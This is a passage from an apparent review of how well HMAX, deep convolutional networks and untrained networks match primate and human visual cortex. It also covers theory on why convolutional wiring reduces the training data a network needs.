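People can tell whether a photograph contains an animal after seeing it for a fiftieth of a second. A noise pattern, called a mask, shown soon after the photograph interrupts most of the signals that would return from later visual areas. The masked task is therefore a fair test for a model that only passes signals forward.

Serre, Oliva and Poggio compared how well HMAX and 24 people could tell 600 photographs with animals from 600 without. The people saw each photograph for 20 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 30 milliseconds and a mask for 80. The animals ranged from close-ups of heads to small figures in cluttered landscapes. The model had about 10 million units and learned its intermediate templates without labels, and only its last stages used labelled photographs. In each of 20 random splits, half of the 1,200 photographs were for training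 and half for testing.

People answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time and the model 82 per cent. For each photograph, the researchers also compared the share of people who answered "animal" with the share of model runs that did. The correlation was 0.84 for bodies that filled the frame, 0.71 for heads and for animals at medium distance, and 0.60 for distant animals. Rotating the photographs by 90 or 180 degrees affected the model and a second group of 14 people in similar ways, although the model had trained only on upright photographs.

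People did better than the model when more than 80 milliseconds separated the start of the photograph from the mask. The model also did worse when the photograph was cluttered. Signals from later areas may help people in both cases. A preliminary version of HMAX with a top-down "spotlight of attention" did significantly better on distant animals.

Agreement on individual photographs is better evidence than equal accuracy, but it still concerns a single task. In *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (2012), HMAX classified scenes better than objects, while human participants showed no such advantage. Eberhardt, Cader and Serre later concluded in *How Deep is the Feature Analysis* (2016) that people may rely on features of intermediate complexity for rapid categorisation, simpler than those in the top layers of modern networks. If so, HMAX could do well on briefly shown photographs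 of animals without modelling IT well.

### Faces and their mirror images

HMAX can also explain some peculiarities of face perception. People find it hard to judge whether the top halves of two faces match when the bottom halves differ, as if they see each face as a whole. *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing* attributes this effect and two related ones to the size of the region a neuron is tuned to. A template that covers most of a face responds differently when any part of the face changes, whereas a template that covers one eye is unaffected by changes elsewhere. The simulations used the responses of 1,000 C2 units.

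In macaques, IT contains several face patches, clusters of neurons that respond mainly to faces. In 2010, Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao reported from recordings that neurons in the middle patches, ML and MF, distinguish between views of a head. In AM, further forward, responses depend little on the view. Neurons in AL, which lies between the middle patches and AM, often respond alike to the left and right profiles but differently to the face seen from the front. If tolerance to changes in view built up gradually, it would not obviously pass through this stage, because the two profiles are the furthest apart of all the views.

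Joel Leibo and colleagues (2017) derived the property from a model in the HMAX tradition that learns views by a Hebbian rule. Write *x* for the list of input values that one view of a face produces, and *Rx* for the list that its mirror image produces. Faces are nearly symmetric, so a head that turns from one side to the other produces both *x* and *Rx* for every angle. With a limit on the total size of its weights, a Hebbian neuron ends up with weights *w* that point along one of the main directions in which the views vary. Mirroring leaves the whole set of views the same, so it must also leave each of these directions in place, apart from a possible change of sign (unless two directions tie):

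*Rw* = *w* or *Rw* = −*w*.

The neuron's response to the mirrored view is therefore

*w* · *Rx* = *Rw* · *x* = ±(*w* · *x*).

If the next stage squares this response, the sign disappears, so the two profiles produce the same output. Pooling over several such units then gives the broader tolerance of AM.

Trained convolutional networks develop the same tuning without a Hebbian rule. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues found it in networks trained to classify objects, even when the training images did not include faces (*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*). Many objects are symmetric, and learning to tell them apart makes the convolutional layers respond to a flipped image with a flipped map of responses. A later unit that pools over the whole map gives the same output for the image and its mirror image, because it ignores where in the map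 each response occurred.

This explanation predicts a sudden change at the layer where units begin to cover the whole image, and Farzmahdi and colleagues found one. For faces, their index of mirror-symmetric tuning was negative in the convolutional layers and became strongly positive at the first fully connected layer. That layer also best matched the recordings of AL's responses to 25 people's faces, each shown in five views. The index peaked at a similar stage in several other convolutional architectures, including HMAX.

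Farzmahdi and colleagues object that a Hebbian model must be exposed to rotating examples of each category before it becomes mirror-symmetric for that category, whereas their networks are also mirror-symmetric for unfamiliar symmetric objects. They add that the Hebbian model treats mirror images alike only when the flip is about the middle of the picture, a restriction that AL neurons don't have. In their networks, the high mirror-symmetry values for faces depended on training, but cars and boats gave high values in early layers even without it, probably because they look symmetric from both the front and the side.

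### Photographs with too little variation

HMAX was respected in computer vision partly for its results on popular collections of labelled photographs. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (2008), Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo tested a much simpler model on such collections. The model consisted of Gabor filters and a few other operations typical of V1, followed by a classifier. It had no later stages to make it tolerant to changes in position, size or pose, yet it did about as well as the best recognition systems of the time.

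The photographs were evidently too easy a test. Photographers tend to put an object in the middle of the frame, at a convenient size and from a familiar angle, and the background is often enough to identify it. Pinto and his co-authors therefore made a test with only two categories, cars and planes, and controlled how much the objects varied in position, size and pose. The V1-like model told them apart easily when they varied little, but its accuracy fell towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing as the variation grew.

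DiCarlo's laboratory then required its tests to be difficult for simple models. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) used 49 three-dimensional objects from seven categories. They rendered each one 40 times in random poses, at sizes that varied fourfold and positions across the whole width of the image, always on a new background. On these 1,960 images, models of V1 and V2 performed near chance and HMAX did only slightly better, though such models do well when the same objects vary less.

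### HMAX's outputs compared with IT neurons

A model can classify images well even if its units behave nothing like neurons, so Robinson and Rolls tested whether the outputs of HMAX and VisNet had properties known from recordings in inferior temporal cortex.

Single IT neurons typically fire strongly to a few images and weakly to most others, so one neuron's firing rate carries a good deal of information about the object. HMAX and VisNet classified new examples about equally well, but HMAX's final units responded to so many images that a single unit's response gave little information about the category.

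The models differed more clearly on scrambled faces. Many IT neurons respond to a face but not to the same parts rearranged, and VisNet's neurons behaved the same way. HMAX's units responded about as strongly to scrambled faces as to intact ones, as expected given that C2 discards the position of each template's best match.

The other two tests involved new views. VisNet learned to respond similarly to different views of an object, even when its appearance changed completely from one view to the next. A simple associative network identified objects poorly from HMAX's outputs, because HMAX has no mechanism for linking views below the classifier. These tests favour a model designed to learn from successive views, and Rolls designed VisNet. The results on scrambling and on single units depend less on that design.

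### The 2014 comparisons: predicting neurons in IT and V4

Three studies published in 2014 compared HMAX with much more accurate networks on recordings from IT. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, again with large variation. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

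They began with thousands of small convolutional networks of one to three layers. Each had random filter weights, and 57 settings determined properties such as the number of layers, receptive field size and pooling type. For every network, the researchers measured how well a linear classifier could name the category from its outputs and how well a weighted sum of the outputs predicted the response at each IT site. The correlation between the two measures was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search that favoured accuracy. The best networks from the accuracy search predicted IT as well as networks from a search that favoured IT fit directly. No single setting predicted IT fit nearly as well as accuracy did.

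This suggested that an even more accurate network should resemble IT more closely. Yamins and colleagues built one using hierarchical modular optimisation (HMO), which searches for good settings and combines several networks. The later networks focus on images that the earlier ones got wrong. The search used different objects, categories and backgrounds from the test, whereas the researchers trained HMAX on the test images themselves, which gave it an advantage.

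The table gives the share of explainable variance that each model predicted, as the median over recording sites.

| Model | IT | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| V1-like | 16% | 11% |
| HMAX | 25% | 24% |
| V2-like | 26% | 34% |
| Category labels only | 15% | 8% |
| HMO, layer 1 | 4% | 8% |
| HMO, layer 2 | 21% | 48% |
| HMO, layer 3 | 36% | 52% |
| HMO, top layer | 48% | 33% |

HMO's top layer predicted nearly twice as much of the variance in IT as HMAX did. HMAX predicted IT no better than a model of V2 did, and it predicted V4 worse than that model, despite its earlier success with V4 neurons and simple outlines. HMO's third layer fitted V4 best and its top layer fitted IT best, which matches the order of the areas in the brain. The researchers had used neural data only to fit the final weighted sums, not to design the layers.

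Accuracy correlated with IT fit at 0.87 across the older models, the simple controls and HMO at various stages of its construction. This pattern did not hold for later networks. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that IT fit declines once accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, passes about 70 per cent.

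Category information alone doesn't explain HMO's success. As the row for category labels shows, a hypothetical observer that knew only the correct category of each image predicted just 15 per cent of the variance in IT. IT neurons also distinguish between images within a category, and HMO captured some of those differences.

Cadieu and colleagues added two networks trained by backpropagation on ImageNet photographs: AlexNet, which had won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, and a refinement of it by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus. Cadieu's team added noise to the networks to match the recordings, then tested how well a classifier could identify an image's category from 80 units of each network or from 80 recording sites. Zeiler and Fergus's network performed as well as IT. All three deep networks did better than V4, while HMAX stayed near chance.

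Zeiler and Fergus's network matched IT's accuracy but left more than 40 per cent of the explainable variance in IT's responses unexplained. Recordings from V4 predicted IT about as well as the networks did, but tended to do best at different sites. Across IT sites, V4's prediction scores correlated at 0.48 with those of Zeiler and Fergus's network, while the scores of the two backpropagation-trained networks correlated with each other at 0.96. The two networks therefore predicted responses well or poorly at nearly the same sites, and V4 seems to carry information about IT that both of them lack.

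### The 2014 comparisons: which images look alike

The third study, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014), used RSA to compare 37 model representations with human and monkey IT. The 96 images showed isolated objects, half of them animate. The human data came from brain scans, and the monkey data came from single-cell recordings that covered 92 of the images. The scores are rank correlations between the models' tables of distances and those from IT. The noise ceiling for human IT ran from 0.26 to 0.48. The study had only two monkeys, which were too few to estimate a ceiling for monkey IT.

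| Model | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| VisNet | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Two-stage convolutional network with random filters | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| HMAX, C2 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| HMAX, all layers | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| HMAX trained with labels | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 27 older models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AlexNet, recombined and reweighted | 0.38 | 0.40 |

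AlexNet's seventh layer did better than any of the older models, although its lead over all 27 combined was statistically reliable only for human IT. HMAX was among the best of the older models. VisNet scored very low, although it did well in Robinson and Rolls's tests. Its training may explain much of the difference. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte trained it on 884 still pictures, which probably did not provide the successive views of one object that its learning rule needs.

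The older models mostly failed to group images as IT does. In IT, human and animal faces form one cluster despite looking quite different, and inanimate objects of all kinds form another. Categories accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the distances between images in human IT, but less than 16 per cent in every older model.

Even AlexNet's seventh layer fell short of the noise ceiling. To see whether it lacked the right features or only weighted them wrongly, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte trained linear classifiers on that layer to distinguish animate from inanimate, faces from non-faces, and bodies from non-bodies. They then weighted these classifiers and AlexNet's layers to fit human IT, and tested the fit on held-out images. The score rose from 0.24 to 0.38, within the noise ceiling. The same procedure gave 0.13 for the 27 older models, worse than combining them with equal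 weights. The older models lacked features that IT has, and reweighting could not add them.

Across 35 of the representations, those that separated animate from inanimate objects more accurately were again more similar to IT, with correlations of 0.75 for human IT and 0.68 for monkey IT. Part of this is almost automatic, since IT itself separates the two groups. But models that arranged the images within each group more like IT does also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.45 for humans and 0.67 for monkeys.

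### Training added to an older structure

HMO, AlexNet and Zeiler and Fergus's network beat the hand-built models but kept their hierarchy of convolution, thresholds and pooling, so training added to this structure rather than replacing it. Yamins and colleagues likewise concluded that high accuracy and a hierarchical architecture work together, and that neither is enough alone.

Many convolutional networks scored poorly, which shows that the structure alone is not enough to match IT. The evidence that accuracy alone is not enough is weaker, because it comes from an observer that knew only the category labels and was not a working vision system. Every network in their search was convolutional, so the search could not test whether an accurate network with a quite different structure would have matched IT as well.

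"Training" also meant different things in different networks. AlexNet and Zeiler and Fergus's network learned their weights by backpropagation. In the first searches by Yamins and colleagues, the filters were random and labelled images were used only to choose settings such as depth and pooling, so selecting for task performance improved the fit to IT by improving the architecture.

Comparing HMAX with AlexNet does not separate the effects of architecture and training. AlexNet had eight layers, while most earlier models had three or four, and the version that Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte tested learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. They also trained a version of HMAX on 884 labelled images, and it matched IT less well than ordinary HMAX. A small number of labels therefore did not help, but this result does not show whether HMAX needed more data, more layers or a better learning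 rule. The study did not include a deep network trained on many images without labels, so it could not establish that labels were necessary.

HMAX still did better than AlexNet in the human participants' early visual areas, where its C2 layer scored 0.22 and AlexNet's best layer scored 0.17, both within the noise ceiling. The trained networks did better only in later areas, where designers had the fewest measurements to build on. None of the three studies reported results for HMAX's architecture trained by backpropagation on a million photographs, or for AlexNet's architecture without training.

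## Why built-in structure can save training data

Comparing HMAX with AlexNet could not show what the wiring alone contributed, but mathematicians can isolate its effect by fixing a task and working out each architecture's sample complexity, the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error. Results usually leave out constant factors. For images with *d* pixels, O(*d*) means some fixed multiple of *d* examples is enough, Ω(*d*) means at least some fixed multiple of *d* is necessary, and O(1) means the number does not grow with *d*.

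### The symmetry of fully connected networks

A fully connected network can compute everything a convolutional one can, so any saving in training data must depend on how the network learns. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that the saving can be very large when training uses ordinary gradient descent from random, normally distributed weights.

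Their proof treats an image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and considers rotations of that space. Such a rotation replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of all the pixels, rather than turning the picture. This scrambles any spatial pattern but preserves the distances and angles between images. Suppose someone rotates all the training and test images, and rotates the starting weights of every first-layer unit to match. Each unit's weighted sum stays the same, so the errors stay the same, and gradient descent makes the same changes in rotated form. Random normal weights have no preferred direction, so rotating them makes no difference on average. A fully connected network therefore learns the scrambled task exactly as well as the original one.

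In one of their simpler examples, each image has a single non-zero pixel, either 1 or −1, and the label is that pixel's sign. Because of the symmetry, the prediction for a new image can depend only on its overlap with each training image (the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products). With fewer than *d*/2 training examples, the new image has at least an even chance of overlapping with none of them. The network then makes the same prediction for 1 as for −1 and is wrong half the time, so its overall error is at least one in four. A convolutional network with a one-pixel filter could learn the rule from one example because it applies the same weight to every pixel.

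The main theorem uses inputs of 2*d* random numbers. The label depends on whether the squares of the first *d* numbers add up to more than the squares of the rest. A fully connected network needs Ω(*d*²) examples, because a learner that does equally well on every rotated version of the task needs enough data to tell those versions apart. A rotation in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* − 1)/2 free angles, and each label supplies at most one bit of information. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so *d* is 1,536 and there are about 1.2 million angles. A suitable convolutional network needs O(1) examples, because its architecture already adds up the squares within each half and it only has to learn how to weigh the two totals.

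Some variants of gradient descent, such as Adam, break the rotation symmetry because they adjust the step size separately for each weight. A fully connected network trained with Adam still learns equally well when the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way. Li and colleagues therefore used a second task, telling two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels with a gap between them. Any learner with the shuffling symmetry needs at least *d*/10 examples to reduce its error to 25 per cent. About six examples are enough for a convolutional network to learn the task perfectly with 95 per cent probability, however large the image is.

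### A signal that can appear anywhere

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) objected that comparing two halves of an image is not much like recognising an object, and in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* they analysed a task closer to vision. Each image consists of *k* patches of *d* numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, the others contain only noise, and the label is the pattern's sign. They also analysed locally connected networks, in which each unit receives input from one patch but has its own weights.

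The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the effect of the noise level, so the last column gives only a sense of scale.

| Network | Examples needed | If *k* and *d* are both 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | At least *k*²*d* | 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | At least *kd*, at most *k*(*k* + *d*) | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | At most *k* + *d* | 200 |

Learning the pattern itself takes about *d* examples. A fully connected network needs *k* times as many because it must find out which pixels belong together, and *k* times as many again because it must learn the pattern separately in each of the *k* places. Local connections remove the first factor of *k*, and weight sharing removes the second.

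### Locality, weight sharing and the speed of learning

Those results give the number of examples needed to reach a fixed error. As the number of examples *P* grows, the error often falls roughly as *P*^(−β). For a function of *d* inputs about which little else is known, β is around 1/*d*, so halving the error takes about 2^*d* times as much data. This exponential growth in the data needed as *d* increases is called the "curse of dimensionality".

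Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, studied targets that are sums of random functions, each of which depends on *t* neighbouring inputs. The learner also works with windows of neighbouring inputs, of size *s*. It uses kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. If the learner's windows are at least as large as the target's,

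β = α / *s*,

where α measures how smooth the target is. The size of the whole input has dropped out. When α is 1 and the windows cover three inputs, halving the error takes 2³ = 8 times as much data. With nine inputs and a window that covers them all, it takes 2⁹ = 512 times as much.

Locality determines β, the rate at which error falls with more data, and weight sharing leaves it unchanged. A learner without weight sharing needs more examples by a factor equal to the number of windows, because it has to learn the same function separately in each one. If the learner's windows are smaller than the target's, its error levels off and more data will not reduce it further.

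The derivation relies partly on non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, though simulations agreed closely with it. Smaller windows also made the error fall faster on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, analysed two-layer networks whose features change during training. When the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, a convolutional network follows exactly the same course as a locally connected one, but faster by a factor equal to the number of positions. The filter's size matters less than in kernel regression. With *D* features at each position, a filter of the right size needs O(*D*) examples and a larger one O(*D* log *D*). The pattern fits equally well at several places in the larger filter, so training stalls until small random differences in the starting weights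 break the tie. These networks can learn that part of a window is irrelevant, which a kernel cannot do because its measure of similarity is fixed. This may be why an oversized filter needs so few extra examples.

However, nearby parts of a photograph are strongly correlated, which can reduce the benefit of sharing weights. Errors at correlated positions tend to add up in a convolutional network, but in a locally connected network they are independent and partly cancel. When Mori and Weber gave each network its best step size, the locally connected network had lower error after short training, and the convolutional network had lower error after long training. Each network trained on each example only once, so longer training also meant more data.

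### Functions built from small functions

Objects have parts, and the parts have parts of their own. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, asked what a hierarchical network gains when its target has this kind of structure. Their example has eight inputs:

*f* = *h*₃( *h*₂₁( *h*₁₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *h*₁₂(*x*₃, *x*₄) ), *h*₂₂( *h*₁₃(*x*₅, *x*₆), *h*₁₄(*x*₇, *x*₈) ) ).

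Each of the seven small functions takes only two numbers. Let *n* be the number of inputs, ε the largest error allowed, and *m* the number of times the functions can be differentiated. A network with one hidden layer cannot exploit the hierarchy, and needs on the order of ε^(−*n*/*m*) units to guarantee that accuracy. A deep network wired like the function needs on the order of (*n* − 1) · ε^(−2/*m*). With eight inputs, an error of 0.1 and *m* = 1, the shallow network needs 100 million units and the deep one 700, ignoring constants.

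The deep network approximates each small function separately, and a function of two inputs is easy to approximate. Because the small functions are smooth, a small error in one causes only a small error in the next. A function of *n* inputs is built from *n* − 1 small functions, so adding inputs adds more of them without making any of them harder to approximate. The network's wiring does not have to match the function exactly, as long as it includes every connection the function uses.

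This advantage comes from locality at each level and does not require weight sharing, because the small functions can all be different. Poggio and colleagues tested this by training two five-layer, locally connected networks on CIFAR-10, one with weight sharing and one without. Both did much better than fully connected networks.

These theorems concern the number of units a network needs, not the number of training examples. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends the idea to data. For functions with this structure, the rate at which the error falls as training examples are added depends on the largest number of inputs to any one small function, not on the size of the whole input. The networks in that result are fully connected, so a deep network can in principle benefit from a hierarchy in the task without having that hierarchy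 built into its connections. Whether gradient descent finds such a solution is a separate question.

The Random Hierarchy Model is an artificial source of data used in recent theory. It starts with one symbol and replaces it with a string of *s* symbols, using one of *m* rules picked at random. It then replaces each new symbol the same way, for *L* levels in total. With *s* = 2, *m* = 4 and *L* = 5, the result is a string of 32 symbols, and each starting symbol can produce 4³¹, or about 5 billion billion, different strings. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn such data from about *m*^*L* examples, here 4⁵ = 1,024, times factors that grow more slowly with depth. The proof assumes that the designer knows *s* and makes the network's patches *s* symbols long.

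Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, used the same kind of data to compare convolutional networks with transformers, which have no built-in restriction to neighbouring inputs. They trained both to predict the last symbol of a string from the others. Both learned the hierarchy one level at a time from correlations between symbols. The convolutional networks improved faster with more data, because weight sharing gave them access to stronger correlations. Their wiring matched the process that generated the strings, and designers can't count on such a close match with photographs.

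### Invariance and the number of labelled examples

Poggio's group also developed a theory of invariance, known as M-theory, to explain how people can learn a new object from one or two examples. In *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013) conjecture that most of the difficulty comes from changes in position, size, viewpoint and lighting. They tested this with rendered images of cars and aeroplanes and a simple classifier that compared raw pixels. One training image per category was enough for good performance when every object had the same position, size, orientation and lighting, but when all of these varied, the classifier stayed close to chance even with 20 per category.

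They proved a version of the conjecture for shifts of position. Suppose an object fills *p* by *p* pixels and can appear anywhere in a window *r* times as wide and high. A linear classifier working on pixels needs on the order of *r*²*p*² examples, because the shifted copies spread over that many dimensions. A linear classifier working on a description that ignores position needs on the order of *p*². For an object 32 pixels wide in a window 320 pixels wide, using that description would reduce the number of labelled examples needed to about a hundredth.

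The theory also explains how a system could compute such a description for an object it has seen only once. Write *gI* for an image *I* after a shift *g*, *t* for a stored template, and ⟨ , ⟩ for the overlap between two images. Then

⟨*gI*, *t*⟩ = ⟨*I*, *g*⁻¹*t*⟩.

Shifting the image has the same effect on its overlap with a template as shifting the template the other way. A system that has stored a copy of the template in every position can therefore compare a new image with every copy and get the same set of overlaps wherever the object is.

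We can check this with a row of just four pixels, where anything shifted off the right end reappears on the left. The template is (1, 2, 0, 0), and the overlaps come from its four shifted copies.

| Image | Overlaps with the four copies | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 5, 1, 0, 6 | 6 | 12 |
| The same, shifted by one: (0, 3, 1, 0) | 6, 5, 1, 0 | 6 | 12 |
| A different image: (3, 0, 1, 0) | 3, 2, 1, 6 | 6 | 12 |

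The first two rows contain the same four numbers in a different order. The third contains different numbers but has the same maximum and sum, so neither measure can distinguish it from the first two. Anselmi and colleagues therefore describe an image by the whole distribution of overlaps for each of several templates. They treat HMAX's maximum as a special case that keeps only part of this information. In their account, simple cells compute the overlaps and complex cells summarise them.

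The templates do not have to resemble the new object, at least for shifts and changes of size. A system could store them by watching unrelated things move, using a learning rule much like VisNet's. Invariance can therefore reduce the need for labelled examples without being innate, though learning it takes unlabelled experience. Rotation in depth is harder because the templates have to come from similar objects, such as other faces, and the invariance is only approximate.

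### Local filters learned from data

Fully connected networks can also learn local structure without having it built in. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a two-layer network on two classes of artificial images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The images had sharp edges, and one class had finer texture than the other. About half of the 100 hidden units developed receptive fields confined to a small region of the image. In related simulations, these fields together covered the whole input and closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

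The researchers then replaced the images with blurrier ones that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but followed a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Accuracy fell only slightly, but no unit became local. Pairwise correlations are therefore not enough to make units local, and the effect must have come from the edges, which involve relations among more than two pixels. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) gives a more exact condition for a single unit. Pixels that take only two extreme values favour local filters most strongly, while some other non-Gaussian distributions produce none.

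Learning this structure took a lot of data. Ingrosso and Goldt used 40 million images of 20 by 20 pixels, or 100,000 images per pixel. They also note that fully connected networks trained on real photographs develop convolutional structure only with special techniques, such as removing weak connections.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are closer to current practice. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes work by Lukoianov and colleagues on which input pixels influence each output pixel. The influence is local in networks trained on natural images but extends across the picture in networks trained on aligned faces. A simple linear filter calculated from the training images has the same pattern, and imperceptible edits to those images can change what a network learns. Architecture still matters. In *Diffusion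 Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), changing a convolutional network's number of channels or its treatment of the image border clearly altered the pictures it generated.

### A prediction about the amount of data

If data can teach a network what a designer would otherwise build in, a correct architectural prior should matter most when data are scarce. Suppose weight sharing reduces the data needed by a factor of eight and β is 1/3. The network without sharing then has twice the error at every training set size. With a small training set, the errors might be 0.4 and 0.2. With a thousand times as much data, they would be 0.04 and 0.02, so the gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.02.

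The prediction has exceptions. In kernel regression, the benefit of locality grows with more data when measured as a ratio, while the absolute gap closes very slowly. With correlated inputs, weight sharing may not help until late in training. A wrong prior may help at first, but if it rules out part of the correct answer, a more flexible network will eventually do better. Researchers can test the general pattern by training different architectures on small and large sets of the same images. Untrained networks are the extreme case, with no training data.

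The theorems are about a network's error on a task or its size, not about brains. M-theory includes the hypothesis that the ventral stream computes invariant descriptions, but its proofs do not depend on that hypothesis. Networks with similar accuracy can also respond to images in quite different ways, as Ingrosso and Goldt's two versions did. Predicting brain alignment from these results therefore requires assuming that wiring which saves data also makes a network's responses more like those of neurons.

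## Networks with random weights, and comparisons with newborns

If a network with random weights matches the brain as well as a trained one does, training cannot have caused the match. To test this, researchers train one copy of a network, leave another at its random starting weights and compare both with the same brain recordings. The untrained network's score can come only from its architecture, its initialisation and the method of comparison.

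The method of comparison matters because an untrained network may easily score above zero. A regression can find useful combinations among thousands of random features, and in V1 even the average brightness of an image is related to the response. A good score for an untrained network shows that training was unnecessary for that score, but not that the network computes what the brain computes.

### Random filters are already selective

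In 2011, Andrew Saxe and colleagues explained why random weights can be useful. Even with random filter weights, a unit that pools the squared outputs of a convolution responds more strongly to some patterns than to others, and keeps its response when the pattern moves.

Their argument uses Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of stripes of different widths. Slide a filter along a row of *n* pixels whose ends join up, square the response at each position and add the squares. The total is

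*R* = (1/*n*) Σₖ |*F*ₖ|² |*X*ₖ|².

Here |*X*ₖ| is the strength of the stripes in the image that repeat *k* times along the row, and |*F*ₖ| is the filter's sensitivity to those stripes. Moving the image changes the stripes' position but not their strength, so *R* stays the same. A filter with random weights is almost never equally sensitive to every width of stripe, so the unit responds more strongly to some widths than to others.

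The table gives *R* for two arbitrary filters of three weights each, on a row of four pixels. Pixels with negative values are darker than average.

| Image | Filter (3, 1, −2) | Filter (1, −2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: (1, 1, 1, 1) | 16 | 4 |
| Wide stripes: (1, 1, −1, −1) | 104 | 20 |
| The same, shifted by one: (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 104 | 20 |
| Narrow stripes: (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 100 |

The first filter prefers wide stripes and the second prefers narrow ones, and the shift makes no difference to either. The many random filters in a layer prefer a range of widths and, in two dimensions, a range of orientations. V1 neurons also prefer stripes of a certain width and orientation, so random convolution could plausibly resemble V1 to some extent. This argument gives much less reason to expect it to resemble IT, where neurons respond to far more complex forms.

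### Two versions of AlexNet and human IT

An untrained network might still match IT, but the 2014 studies had not compared AlexNet with and without training. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020) made that comparison, using the 92 images from Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's study and brain scans of 15 adults. The scans used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons.

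The study used RSA to compare seven layers of each of two networks with human IT. One was the standard AlexNet. The other was a variant that began with fixed edge-detecting filters that remove colour, and that replaced AlexNet's original normalisation step with batch normalisation, a more recent method. The study tested the variant untrained, trained with labels, and trained without labels by a method called DeepCluster.

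| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy after training | Effect of training on the match to IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | With labels | 57% | Better in layers 2 to 7 |
| Variant | With labels | 36% | Worse in layers 2 to 5 |
| Variant | Without labels | 36% | Worse in layers 1 to 4 |

The untrained variant matched IT better than the trained standard AlexNet did in layers 1, 2, 3 and 5, and about as well in the other three. Truzzi and Cusack concluded that for some networks the architecture may contribute more than the learned weights.

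In the standard AlexNet, by contrast, training improved nearly every layer. The variant also wasn't entirely random, because a person had chosen its edge filters. Truzzi and Cusack reply that an edge detector did much worse than AlexNet in the 2014 study, but that detector had no random convolutional layers after it. Training hurt the variant's early and middle layers most, and made no reliable difference in its last two layers, which people usually compare with IT.

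None of the networks reached the noise ceiling. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte originally found a smaller gap between their best model and the ceiling, but Truzzi and Cusack note that a later correction makes that gap similar to the one they found.

### Four learning rules and an untrained network

Leutenegger (2026) made a stronger claim for architecture, concerning V1, in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, which came out in April. The study compared a small untrained convolutional network with copies trained by four different learning rules. The network had three convolutional layers, and the trained copies learned from 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels.

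Besides backpropagation, the study included three learning rules meant to be closer to biology. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights, so the network doesn't need a copy of its forward weights. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the weights change to reduce the prediction errors. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity strengthens or weakens a connection depending on which of its two cells fires first.

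The brain data were fMRI responses of three people to 720 photographs of objects from the THINGS collection. The scores in the table are rank correlations from RSA, averaged over five sets of starting weights. LOC is the lateral occipital complex, a brain region that responds more to intact objects than to scrambled ones. The last column is the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

| Area | Untrained | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Predictive coding | Spike timing | Lower bound |
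|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| V2 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| LOC | −0.003 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| IT | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.021 |

At V1, the untrained network scored more than twice as high as the one trained by backpropagation, and it was the only network to reach the lower bound. At LOC, however, three of the four trained networks scored reliably higher than the untrained one. At IT, the data were too noisy to distinguish any two networks.

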